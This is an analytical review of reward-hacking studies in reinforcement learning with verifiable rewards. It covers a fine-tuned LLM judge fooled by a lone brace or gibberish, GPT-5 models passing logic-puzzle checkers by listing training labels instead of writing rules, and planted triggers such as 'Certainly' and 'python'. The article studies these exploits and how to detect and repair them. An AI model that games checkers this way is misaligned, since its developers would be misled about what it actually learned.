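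The case for adding a language model is stronger when answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed, and human labels agreed with o3 on 94% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't be used to calculate either checker's overall error rate, but developers who need to grade such answers will find it hard to rely on rules alone.

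### Why a hybrid checker inherits its judge's false positives

A hybrid checker rejects a correct answer only if both the rules and its *judge*, the language model that reviews rejections, reject it. If the rules reject a share n₁ of correct answers and the judge rejects a share n₂ of those, the hybrid's false-negative rate is

n = n₁ × n₂

On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify rejects 6.5% of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, recovers half of them. The formula gives a false-negative rate of 3.25% for the hybrid checker, which agrees with the 96.8% recall Huang and colleagues measured.

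False positives add up instead. If the rules accept a share f₁ of wrong answers, and the judge accepts a share f₂ of the wrong answers that the rules reject, then

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂

With strict rules, f₁ is close to zero and f is close to f₂. Precise rules give no protection, because the judge can overturn any rejection. The judge also cannot correct a false positive in the rules, such as accepting 10,001 for 10,000, because it never sees the answers that the rules accept.

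The rules reject every nonsense answer, so the judge alone decides whether the hybrid accepts it. Ordinary test data makes this risk look small because the rules settle most ordinary responses, which keeps the hybrid's precision on DeepScaleR at 98.6% even with the untuned judge.

### The training runs

Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. They applied updates in mini-batches of 256. If that number counts problems, each iteration of 1,024 problems made four updates, for a total of about 1,800 by iteration 450. They also set the KL coefficient to zero, which removed the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so nothing in the reward discouraged the policy from writing text that the base model would almost never produce.

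One run used Math-Verify alone, a second added the untuned DeepSeek model as a judge, and a third used a version of that judge fine-tuned to give shorter and more accurate verdicts. For the training data, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 DeepScaleR problems outside the test set, had a 32-billion-parameter model answer them, and collected the small DeepSeek model's verdicts on those answers. They kept the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o, about 20,000 examples. The fine-tuned judge was therefore trained on a capable model's attempts to solve the problems.

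On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

GPT-4o supplied the oracle reward at each saved checkpoint. The table shows the static results on DeepScaleR alongside the training results. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Checker | Static precision | Static recall | Score, revised paper | Best checkpoint, first version | Checker reward against oracle reward |
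|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | 55.1 | Close throughout |
| With untuned judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | 58.3 | Close throughout |
| With fine-tuned judge | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | 58.1 | Split near iteration 450 |

With the fine-tuned judge, the checker reward jumped at about iteration 450 without a matching rise in the oracle reward. Benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed. The static test gave almost no warning of this, because the two hybrids differ by 0.3 points of precision and the one that failed has the higher recall.

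The first version reported the score of each run's best checkpoint, which can hide an exploit. The run that collapsed scored 58.1, almost as high as the healthy hybrid run, presumably because its best checkpoint came before the collapse. From those scores alone, a reader would have had little reason to prefer either checker.

The untuned judge raised the score by a modest 2.3 points in the revised paper, and training took 25.7% longer, according to Gupta and Joshi. In the first version, the gap between the best checkpoints was 3.2 points when a rule-based checker graded the benchmarks and 2.0 points when GPT-4o did, so some of the apparent gain may have come from the grading.

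### How a single brace earned a reward

Huang and colleagues read the responses and found that the two main triggers were a lone symbol such as "{" and a long string of random characters.

In the lone-symbol example, the problem is to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer is 0.3. The policy's extracted answer is "{". Math-Verify can't match this to 0.3, so it passes the answer to the judge. The judge fills in 0.3 from the reference in its prompt, treats the answer as the set {0.3}, and accepts it on the grounds that a set with one element is equivalent to that element.

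In the other example, the reference answer is 2039191 and the policy answers with gibberish. The judge's reasoning is little more than a copy of the gibberish, and it then marks the two answers as equivalent.

Neither trigger depends on the problem, so a policy can use either one to exploit this judge regardless of the question. That makes both triggers far more useful for exploitation than a loose tolerance.

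The jump near iteration 450 marks when the exploit became common enough to move the average, but the first rewarded brace could have come much earlier. The timing is also only as precise as the checkpoint spacing, which was 50 iterations or more in the one run for which the paper tabulates both rewards.

Huang and colleagues also found the exploit when they repeated the DeepScaleR experiment on two other datasets. The rewards separated near iteration 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about iteration 200 on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many disciplines. They may have separated earlier on WebInstruct because rules reject more answers to such questions, which leaves more decisions to the judge, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

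Another run shows that a hybrid checker doesn't have to fail this way. Its judge was xVerify-3B, a model fine-tuned to output a verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

| Iteration | Checker reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2% |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
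| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

The gap never exceeded 0.0036, or about four wrongly rewarded responses per thousand, and it showed no upward trend. The policy's AIME score more than tripled. The run continued for 100 iterations after the point where the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge had failed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and an exploit that appears at iteration 450 with one judge could appear at iteration 900 with another.

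### The rules held, and the repair opened the gap

In these runs, the policy exploited the language model that the researchers had added to reduce false negatives, and it never visibly exploited Math-Verify. The exploit is therefore evidence about this particular repair. It doesn't show a policy finding a gap in hand-written code, let alone in hardened code.

Hardening makes a checker accept fewer answers, while a hybrid checker accepts more. A developer who reads that rules miss 12% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1 will naturally want to accept more. Doing so immediately improves measured recall, but the harm depends on answers that have not been written yet. A language model used without rules can also reject more correct answers and accept more wrong ones than rules do. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct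 answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides related evidence from outside mathematics. It studied decisions governed by policies written as executable code, where a program can calculate the exact reward for every response. The researchers degraded the checker in seven ways. One version biased towards acceptance lowered the model's true reward in every replication run, and a second version, built differently, lowered it further. The task is very different from answer checking, but it avoids a weakness of the Huang experiment, which had to estimate the true reward with another language model.

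That weakness affects the clean runs more than the exploited one. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary responses, but that comparison didn't test it on exploits. In separate tests by Zhao and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, GPT-4o wrongly accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 14.6% of the time on average. A gap between checker reward and oracle reward clearly shows that something has gone wrong, but if the two stay close, the policy may be behaving well or may have found an exploit that both accept. Such an exploit seems unlikely for Math-Verify, because it would have to work on both a rule-based checker and a language model, and somewhat less unlikely for a hybrid checker.

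### Was the policy too weak to exploit the untuned judge?

The untuned judge is harder to explain because it was also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to about 471 DeepScaleR problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, including lone symbols, random characters and claims such as "The answer is correct". The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Average of 13 kinds | Result in training |
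|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned DeepSeek, 1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% | No visible exploit |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek, 1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% | Exploit near iteration 450 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | No visible exploit |

The result for xVerify-3B follows from how rarely it accepts a trigger. A trigger that passes with probability t earns more reward on average than an honest attempt only on problems that the policy solves less often than t. A lone symbol passes xVerify-3B about once in 500 attempts, so it helps only on problems that the policy solves less than about 0.2% of the time. With the fine-tuned judge, that threshold rises to 29.5%.

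But the threshold against the untuned judge is 23.6%, not much lower. Gibberish works about twice as often on the untuned judge as on the fine-tuned one. These numbers don't obviously explain why one run collapsed and the other didn't.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the untuned judge's weakness. Gupta and Joshi generalize this, saying that a policy cannot exploit a trigger it is too weak to produce. The principle is hard to dispute but doubtful as an explanation of this case.

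The policy's weakness is a questionable explanation because the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write "{" and gibberish when it was trained on the same problems with the fine-tuned judge, which rewarded them. Writing a brace takes no mathematical ability, and the untuned judge accepts lone symbols almost a quarter of the time. If weakness is the explanation, the policy must have been unlikely to produce a trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and that depends on what it tends to write and on luck as much as on its ability.

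Luck could explain much of the difference between the two runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 runs against a language-model judge collapsed, although the runs differed only in random seed. If every judge failed in half of its runs, two runs with identical judges would produce one exploit and one clean run half the time. The repeats on Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct make it unlikely that the DeepScaleR exploit was a fluke, but they are much weaker evidence that the untuned judge's clean run was typical.

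The prompts differed as well. In the static tests, the untuned judge saw only the reference and the extracted answer, with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge also saw the question, and its prompt had no instruction about nonsense. The published examples of the exploit show that the fine-tuned judge kept this prompt during training. If the untuned judge also kept its static-test prompt, fine-tuning was one of at least three differences between the runs. The missing instruction about nonsense is an obvious possible cause of the exploit, given what the policy learned to write.

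The average attack rates may also be misleading, because the researchers picked one symbol at random from a short list for each problem, whereas a policy can learn to use whichever symbol works best. Perhaps "{" passed the fine-tuned judge far more often than 29.5% of the time, while the untuned judge had no trigger that reliable. If so, the untuned judge was harder to exploit because its mistakes were inconsistent. This would fit the planted-gap experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

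If policy strength affects hacking, it could increase or decrease it. A stronger policy can write more persuasive fakes, such as invented justifications, which the untuned judge accepted 25.5% of the time. But it also solves more problems without faking, which leaves fewer where a fake would earn more reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after training on examples of it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. This suggests that a policy's existing tendencies matter and that size alone predicts hacking poorly.

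The runs that led to the hypothesis can't test it because they all started from the same policy. A direct test would keep the untuned judge and its prompt fixed, train policies of different strengths against it, and repeat each run with several seeds. Swapping the two judges' prompts would show how much the instruction about nonsense contributed. Each of the original runs took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs.

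## A deterministic logic checker gamed from about step 250

The policy that learned to answer with a single brace exploited a language model, and the hand-written rules that ran before it had rejected the brace. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues trained a policy against a checker that marks logic puzzles instead of mathematics and contains no language model. The policy still learned to earn rewards without doing the task. The checker had no known coding error, but it tested for less than its designers wanted.

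### The task and its checker

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a set of about 19,000 that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to work out what the eastbound trains have in common. Here is a small invented example:

| Train | Its only car | Label |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | red, long | eastbound |
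| train1 | red, short | westbound |
| train2 | blue, long | eastbound |
| train3 | blue, short | westbound |

The eastbound trains are the ones with a long car. The model must write this as a rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_len(C, long).`

This means "train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is long". The task in the prompt is to write a rule in this form with as few conditions as possible.

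The checker adds the model's answer to the facts about the trains, then uses Prolog to work out whether each train is eastbound. The answer passes if Prolog returns yes for every eastbound train and no for every westbound one. The checker doesn't compare the answer with the rule that generated the puzzle, because a model can write the same rule in many ways, and sometimes a different rule fits the examples equally well. Comparing the text would reject some correct answers, just as string comparison rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. The 2025 paper describes the checker as a "perfect symbolic judge".

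### How a list of labels passes

Suppose the model answers the invented puzzle like this:

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).`

These are two facts copied from the labels in the prompt. Prolog returns yes for train0 and train2 because the answer lists them. It returns no for train1 and train3 because it treats anything it can't prove as false. All four results match the labels, so the answer passes even though it contains no rule and doesn't use the cars.

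Listing the westbound trains remains easy as the puzzles get harder. The first of the benchmark's 20 levels has two trains and a rule with one condition. The last has 32 trains and a rule with five conditions, but half the trains are westbound, so a list needs only 16 names.

Helff and colleagues found two versions of the shortcut in the answers of finished models. GPT-5 Mini simply listed the eastbound trains. GPT-5 wrote something that looks more like a rule:

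`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); ...; has_car(T, car10_1).`

The semicolons mean "or", so a train counts as eastbound if it has any of the named cars. Each car belongs to one train, so this is still the same list of trains, identified by their cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may be encouraging models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for an answer of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, and this version has that form.

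Both versions are false positives, but their cause differs from the parser faults in math checkers. A parser that turns a² into a is a *faulty check*, because the code doesn't do what its programmer intended. The train checker is a correct *check of too weak a property*. It tests whether an answer labels these particular trains correctly, and a list does. The designers wanted an answer that states a pattern in the trains' attributes, but they had no test for that.

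Tests on ordinary right and wrong answers can expose a faulty parser, but the train checker would pass them because it accepts good rules and rejects rules that mislabel a train. To find its gap, a programmer has to think of an answer that satisfies the checker without doing the task.

### Which finished models used the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it labelled the trains correctly but failed when the objects were renamed. The table gives the counts for some of the models.

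| Model | Basic and easy (500) | Medium (250) | Hard (250) | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, medium effort | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
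| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano used the shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles and found a real rule for 3%. The original checker would therefore have scored it at about 77% on these puzzles, far above GPT-5's 50%, even though GPT-5 is much better at the task.

Most shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles, even when GPT-5 Nano is excluded. The other models produced 4 shortcuts in the two easier tiers and 128 in the two harder ones. But models also fail more often on hard puzzles. GPT-5 Nano used the shortcut on 15% of easy puzzles, 59% of medium ones and 74% of hard ones. Among only the puzzles for which it found no real rule, it used the shortcut on 57%, 67% and 76%. So most of the increase came from failing more often, although the model also became more likely to use the shortcut when it failed. For GPT-5 Mini at medium effort, that share didn't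 rise. It was about 11% on medium puzzles and 9% on hard ones.

The effect of reasoning effort is less clear than the original results suggested. GPT-5 Mini produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high, which Helff and colleagues took as evidence that more reasoning leads to more gaming. But in their group's later and larger comparison, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, other models peaked at medium effort. GPT-5 Nano produced 70, 368 and 325 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, produced 4, 57 and 11. Perhaps a model needs some reasoning to come up with a list, and more reasoning helps it find the real rule. GPT-OSS 120B did solve more puzzles properly at high effort, 67.5% against 55%.

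Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models in their study without such training used it, though they had to presume how OpenAI trained its closed models. RLVR is not sufficient, because OLMo-3 32B was trained with it and produced no shortcuts. On the leaderboard, 30 of the 56 entries have no shortcuts, including capable reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI's models account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts. This suggests a more specific cause than RLVR, such as the tasks or checkers that OpenAI used in training.

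The two OLMo models are more closely matched. OLMo-3.1 32B had the same training set-up as OLMo-3 32B but more RLVR, and it produced 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 32B produced none. This is consistent with longer training bringing out the shortcut, but 13 in 1,000 is a small number, and the comparison doesn't show which training tasks rewarded the behavior.

### The training runs

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench. The starting model had learned to write out its reasoning but hadn't yet gone through RLVR. One copy received rewards from the original label checker, and the other from a stricter checker that renames the objects. The runs were otherwise identical, and each took about 500 steps (about 48 hours on 64 H100 GPUs).

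The researchers scored the responses in both runs with both checkers. The stricter test's score was the oracle reward for the copy trained on the label checker. They needed this second score because the label checker gives a list and a real rule the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that such errors can't be detected from a training record without other information about correctness.

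In the run with the label checker, the checker and oracle rewards rose together until about step 250. The checker reward then kept climbing while the oracle reward levelled off. By the end of the run, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. If each response scored either 0 or 10, about 35% of responses were passing only because of the shortcut.

The oracle reward stalled but didn't collapse as it had with the fine-tuned judge in the Huang experiment. This may be because, under GRPO, the policy learns nothing more from a hard puzzle once every response to it passes, whether the response gives a rule or a list. The policy can keep the rules it has learned on easier puzzles without finding any new ones.

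As with the brace, the model must have first been rewarded for a list before the two rewards diverged. The starting model probably wrote few lists, since the two rewards agreed for so long. It is therefore hard to argue that training only preserved an existing habit.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify reward hacking, and its toy experiment suggests why a list would spread. The experiment trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, with planted wrong answers that the checker would accept. At the start, about 13% of the network's rewarded probability went to wrong answers. When each planted answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because rejections on the other problems also discouraged that answer. When the same answer worked on every problem, the share ended at an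 average of 16% across ten runs. The runs varied widely, and half ended below the starting level, but with a larger learning rate the share clearly increased in all ten.

A model can pass the checker on every SLR-Bench puzzle by listing the eastbound trains, copied from the prompt. The names differ between puzzles, but the procedure is the same. Li and colleagues argue that what matters is how the model computes a response, even if the text changes. If so, rewarding a list on one puzzle should make lists more likely on others.

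The run meets three of the four standards for a documented late exploit: the checker was rule-based, the false positives grew with training, and a separate test exposed them. It misses the fourth because nobody had hardened the label checker before the run, so the exploit is evidence about an unrepaired checker. Helff and colleagues knew about the gap when they set up the experiment, although they hadn't planted it.

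### Why renaming the objects stops every list

The repair, which Helff and colleagues call *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, makes a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. Colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same, and so does the pattern. The checker then runs the model's original answer on the copy. In the invented puzzle, the results would be:

| New name | Old name | Car | Correct result | Rule about long cars | List of train0 and train2 |
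|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t5 | train0 | red, long | yes | yes | no |
| t8 | train1 | red, short | no | no | no |
| t2 | train2 | blue, long | yes | yes | no |
| t6 | train3 | blue, short | no | no | no |

The rule still works because it never mentioned a train by name. The list fails because the copy contains no train0 or train2.

A narrower patch would have been easier to evade. If the programmer had banned only bare facts, GPT-5's list of cars would still have passed, because it has the form of a rule. Banning the names themselves would catch both versions, but a model could evade that ban by having Prolog build a name from pieces, such as "train" and "0". Renaming tests whether the answer still works without the old names, so it catches any list that depends on them, including versions nobody has seen.

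Hardening a checker usually makes it reject some correct answers. Renaming creates no new false negatives among rules that refer only to attributes, because such rules give the same results on both copies of the puzzle.

When Helff and colleagues used the renaming test as the reward, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero for the whole run of about 500 steps, about 250 steps past the point where gaming began in the other run. The result favors the repair, but it comes from one run with one fairly small model.

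It is also weaker evidence than the gap in the unrepaired run, because this time there was no independent check. The renaming test supplied the reward, and the only other score came from the more permissive label checker. An exploit that passed both would have left the gap at zero.

An answer could do that by describing each eastbound train by its attributes, for example "a train is eastbound if it has a red long car, or a blue long car", until it had covered them all. This is still a list, but renaming doesn't affect it. It would be much harder to write than a list of names, since the model has to find a description of each eastbound train that fits no westbound one. A programmer could test the answer on new trains, but that might reject a reasonable rule that fits all the examples in the prompt and differs from the one that generated them.

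Another possible gap is that the new names may be fixed in advance. In the example on AIML-TUDA's leaderboard, train0 becomes iso_t0, and according to the group's tool page, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the dataset now includes the renamed checking program. If the names are fixed, a model could pass by listing iso_t0 and the other new names. A model is unlikely to find this exploit by chance, because the prompt shows only the old names and it would have to guess the new ones. Choosing random names after the model has answered would prevent the exploit.

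### How far the case applies to math answers

Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same behavior occurs in mathematics. But final-answer checkers have the same weakness of testing only part of what developers may want. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Better parsing can't fix this, because the checker never examines the steps. Gupta and Joshi also describe a related limit for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's core program certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem.

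However, the train puzzles are unusually easy to game, because the prompt contains the labels that the checker requires and a policy can pass by copying them. In most math problems the reference answer is hidden, so a policy usually has to calculate, remember or guess the right number. The most similar known gap in math checkers is accepting an unsolved inequality, which a policy can also copy from the question.

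The repair is harder to transfer to math problems. Gupta and Joshi classify it as task-specific, and it works because a train's name doesn't affect its direction. The numbers in a math problem usually affect the answer, so if a checker changes them, the original answer may no longer be correct.

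## Arithmetic checkers with gaps planted on purpose

To compare different gaps, Egashira and colleagues took a perfect arithmetic checker, planted one kind of error in it at a time, and trained a fresh copy of the same model against each version. A checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed the policy. A version that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the policy's accuracy by a few points, while the policy trained against a version that accepted any response containing the word "python" stopped getting sums right.

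### One error per run

Each problem is a sum of three to six decimal numbers. A program generates new problems without limit, so the policy never trains on the same one twice and can't gain by memorising answers. The perfect checker and the flawed checker both score every response, and the perfect checker's score serves as an exact oracle reward.

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps of 256 responses each. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect checker. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

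| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the reference | 66.9% | 50.8% |
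| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the flawed runs into three groups. In a *delay*, the oracle reward lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. In a *plateau*, it rises and then levels off well below the clean run. In a *collapse*, it falls. Random errors and false negatives mostly caused delays, while false positives with a learnable trigger caused plateaus or collapses. The pattern held across three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

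False negatives do limited harm here because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection library to misidentify the language, exploiting a gap that nobody had planted. OLMo still had to get the arithmetic right to earn a reward, so its accuracy could keep improving.

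The tolerance has the opposite effect. With a reference of 79.637, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.67 to 87.60. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer fell inside the tolerance, so nearly every response passed and GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from. Ordinary attempts at a sum produce near misses, so the policy could pass without learning a trick.

Part of the improvement before the plateau may come from the policy becoming less random rather than better at arithmetic. Untrained Qwen gets 20.6% of the sums right at the sampling temperature used in training, and 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes its word choices less random. Training against a loose tolerance could have a similar effect.

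A 10% tolerance is far looser than a sensible programmer would choose for sums, but Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, the value in the checker that Xin audited. The model's accuracy stayed flat throughout training at that tolerance and collapsed at every looser one. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding near misses put little pressure on it to improve.

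### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

Egashira and colleagues then cut the tolerance in half by accepting errors on only one side of the reference. The new checker accepts fewer wrong answers, yet the policy ended up less accurate, especially with OLMo.

They suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose a policy can't calculate exactly and its answers scatter around some central value. It does best when that value is in the middle of the accepted range. With a 10% tolerance on both sides of 79.637, the middle is the correct answer. If the checker accepts only errors above the reference, the range runs from 79.637 to about 87.60, and the middle is about 83.62, which is 5% too high.

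Ranking checkers by their measured false-positive rate would favor the one-sided checker, which has the lower rate before training but is worse to train against. A patch that closes half of a gap can therefore produce a worse policy than no patch.

Two errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" gap. In one version of this checker, the combination only delayed Qwen, which switched to Chinese and so rarely wrote "Certainly". Fixing only the false negatives from the English rule would have encouraged a return to English, where the "Certainly" gap had held Qwen's accuracy to 64.3%. With OLMo, the same combination caused a complete collapse.

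### Conditional advantage

The two keywords earned the same reward but had very different effects. When trained on "Certainly", the policy typically opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. When trained on "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. In one example it gave −33.05 for a sum equal to 79.637.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They take the advantage A\* that each response would get from the perfect checker, and average it over S, the set of responses that contain the trigger:

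C(t) = (1/|S|) × Σ A\*, summed over S

In a hypothetical group of four responses, two are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

| Response | Correct | A\* | Contains "Certainly" | Contains "python" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | +1 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | −1 | yes | yes |
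| 4 | no | −1 | no | yes |

"Certainly" has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33, and "python" has (−1 − 1)/2, or −1. If the value is positive, responses with the trigger are better than average, so rewarding the trigger also rewards some good work, whereas if it is negative, rewarding the trigger rewards mostly bad work.

To test whether this predicts the outcome, Egashira and colleagues sampled 9,216 responses from untrained OLMo and listed three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 copies of the model for up to 300 steps, each with a checker that accepted a different phrase. They published examples of four outcomes.

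| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" is just as negative but started at less than half the frequency, and it disappeared. Correct answers don't need the phrase to earn a reward, and most don't contain it, so it became rarer as the policy learned to solve the sums.

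The phrase "Add the first" was even rarer at the start, but it spread because it is a natural part of a correct solution. Rewarding correct solutions also reinforced the phrase. Once it was common, wrong answers containing it passed too, and progress stalled.

Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in accuracy in these results follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit a simple product. "To the result" has the largest product in absolute value, yet it did far less damage than "reason step by". The sign of the advantage seems to determine the kind of damage, and frequency determines whether a trigger with negative advantage persists long enough to cause any.

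The trigger's reliability also affects how much the policy exploits it. When "python" worked 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. A plausible explanation is that the policy learned to solve most problems before it learned to use the trigger. A trigger that works half the time earns more reward than honest attempts when the policy solves only 20% of problems, but it earns less once the policy solves more than half, which happens quickly on this task. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only the perfect checker's verdicts, so it can't explain why the trigger's reliability made a difference.

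Some triggers are also hard for the policy to learn to produce. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, the policy usually learned to hit the range with less than 30% of its wrong answers, and the gap only delayed training. Wider ranges and ranges near the policy's usual answer length were easier to exploit.

### How a rare trigger could surface late

Conditional advantage is one way a late exploit can arise. A trigger that tends to accompany correct work can spread while accuracy is rising, so both the checker reward and the oracle reward look healthy early in the run. But the rarest phrases in the OLMo experiment appeared in 5% of responses, or about 13 per step, and a trigger that surfaces only after hundreds of steps could be far rarer.

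Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested rarer triggers. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and gave it a hidden bonus for using a particular word.

| Word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
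| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The experiment shows that a word almost absent at the start can become widespread within about a hundred steps. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no trigger is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays the exploit, goes beyond the data. The three lowest percentages match one, two and three stories out of 640, so the starting rate for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story, and nobody tested a word a hundred times rarer.

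A study of language-model judges produced later exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. They used an odds ratio to measure how closely each preferred feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good responses than in bad ones.

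On an instruction-following task, features with odds ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 led to visible exploits at steps 116, 301 and 478. On a healthcare task, ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 led to exploits at steps 68, 91 and 460. The policy never exploited the other two of the eight planted preferences, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced those features too rarely to discover them in the time available. Six exploits are a small sample, but within each task, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier exploits, as conditional advantage would suggest. An exploit can also take almost 500 steps to appear even when the gap has been there from the start.

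These timings may not apply to answer checkers. In both experiments, the trigger earned a bonus on top of the reward for good work, so the policy always gained by adding it. With an answer checker, the trigger helps only when the answer would otherwise be wrong, which happens less often as the policy improves. This may be why "let me verify" disappeared, while features that were less common in good responses still took over in the judge experiment.

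How often a policy cheats at the start is also, on its own, a weak predictor of when hacking sets in. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses cheat. A policy that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Sampling more responses per problem or ordering the problems from easy to hard could make the onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until late in training, where correct answers are scarce and compete less with the exploit.

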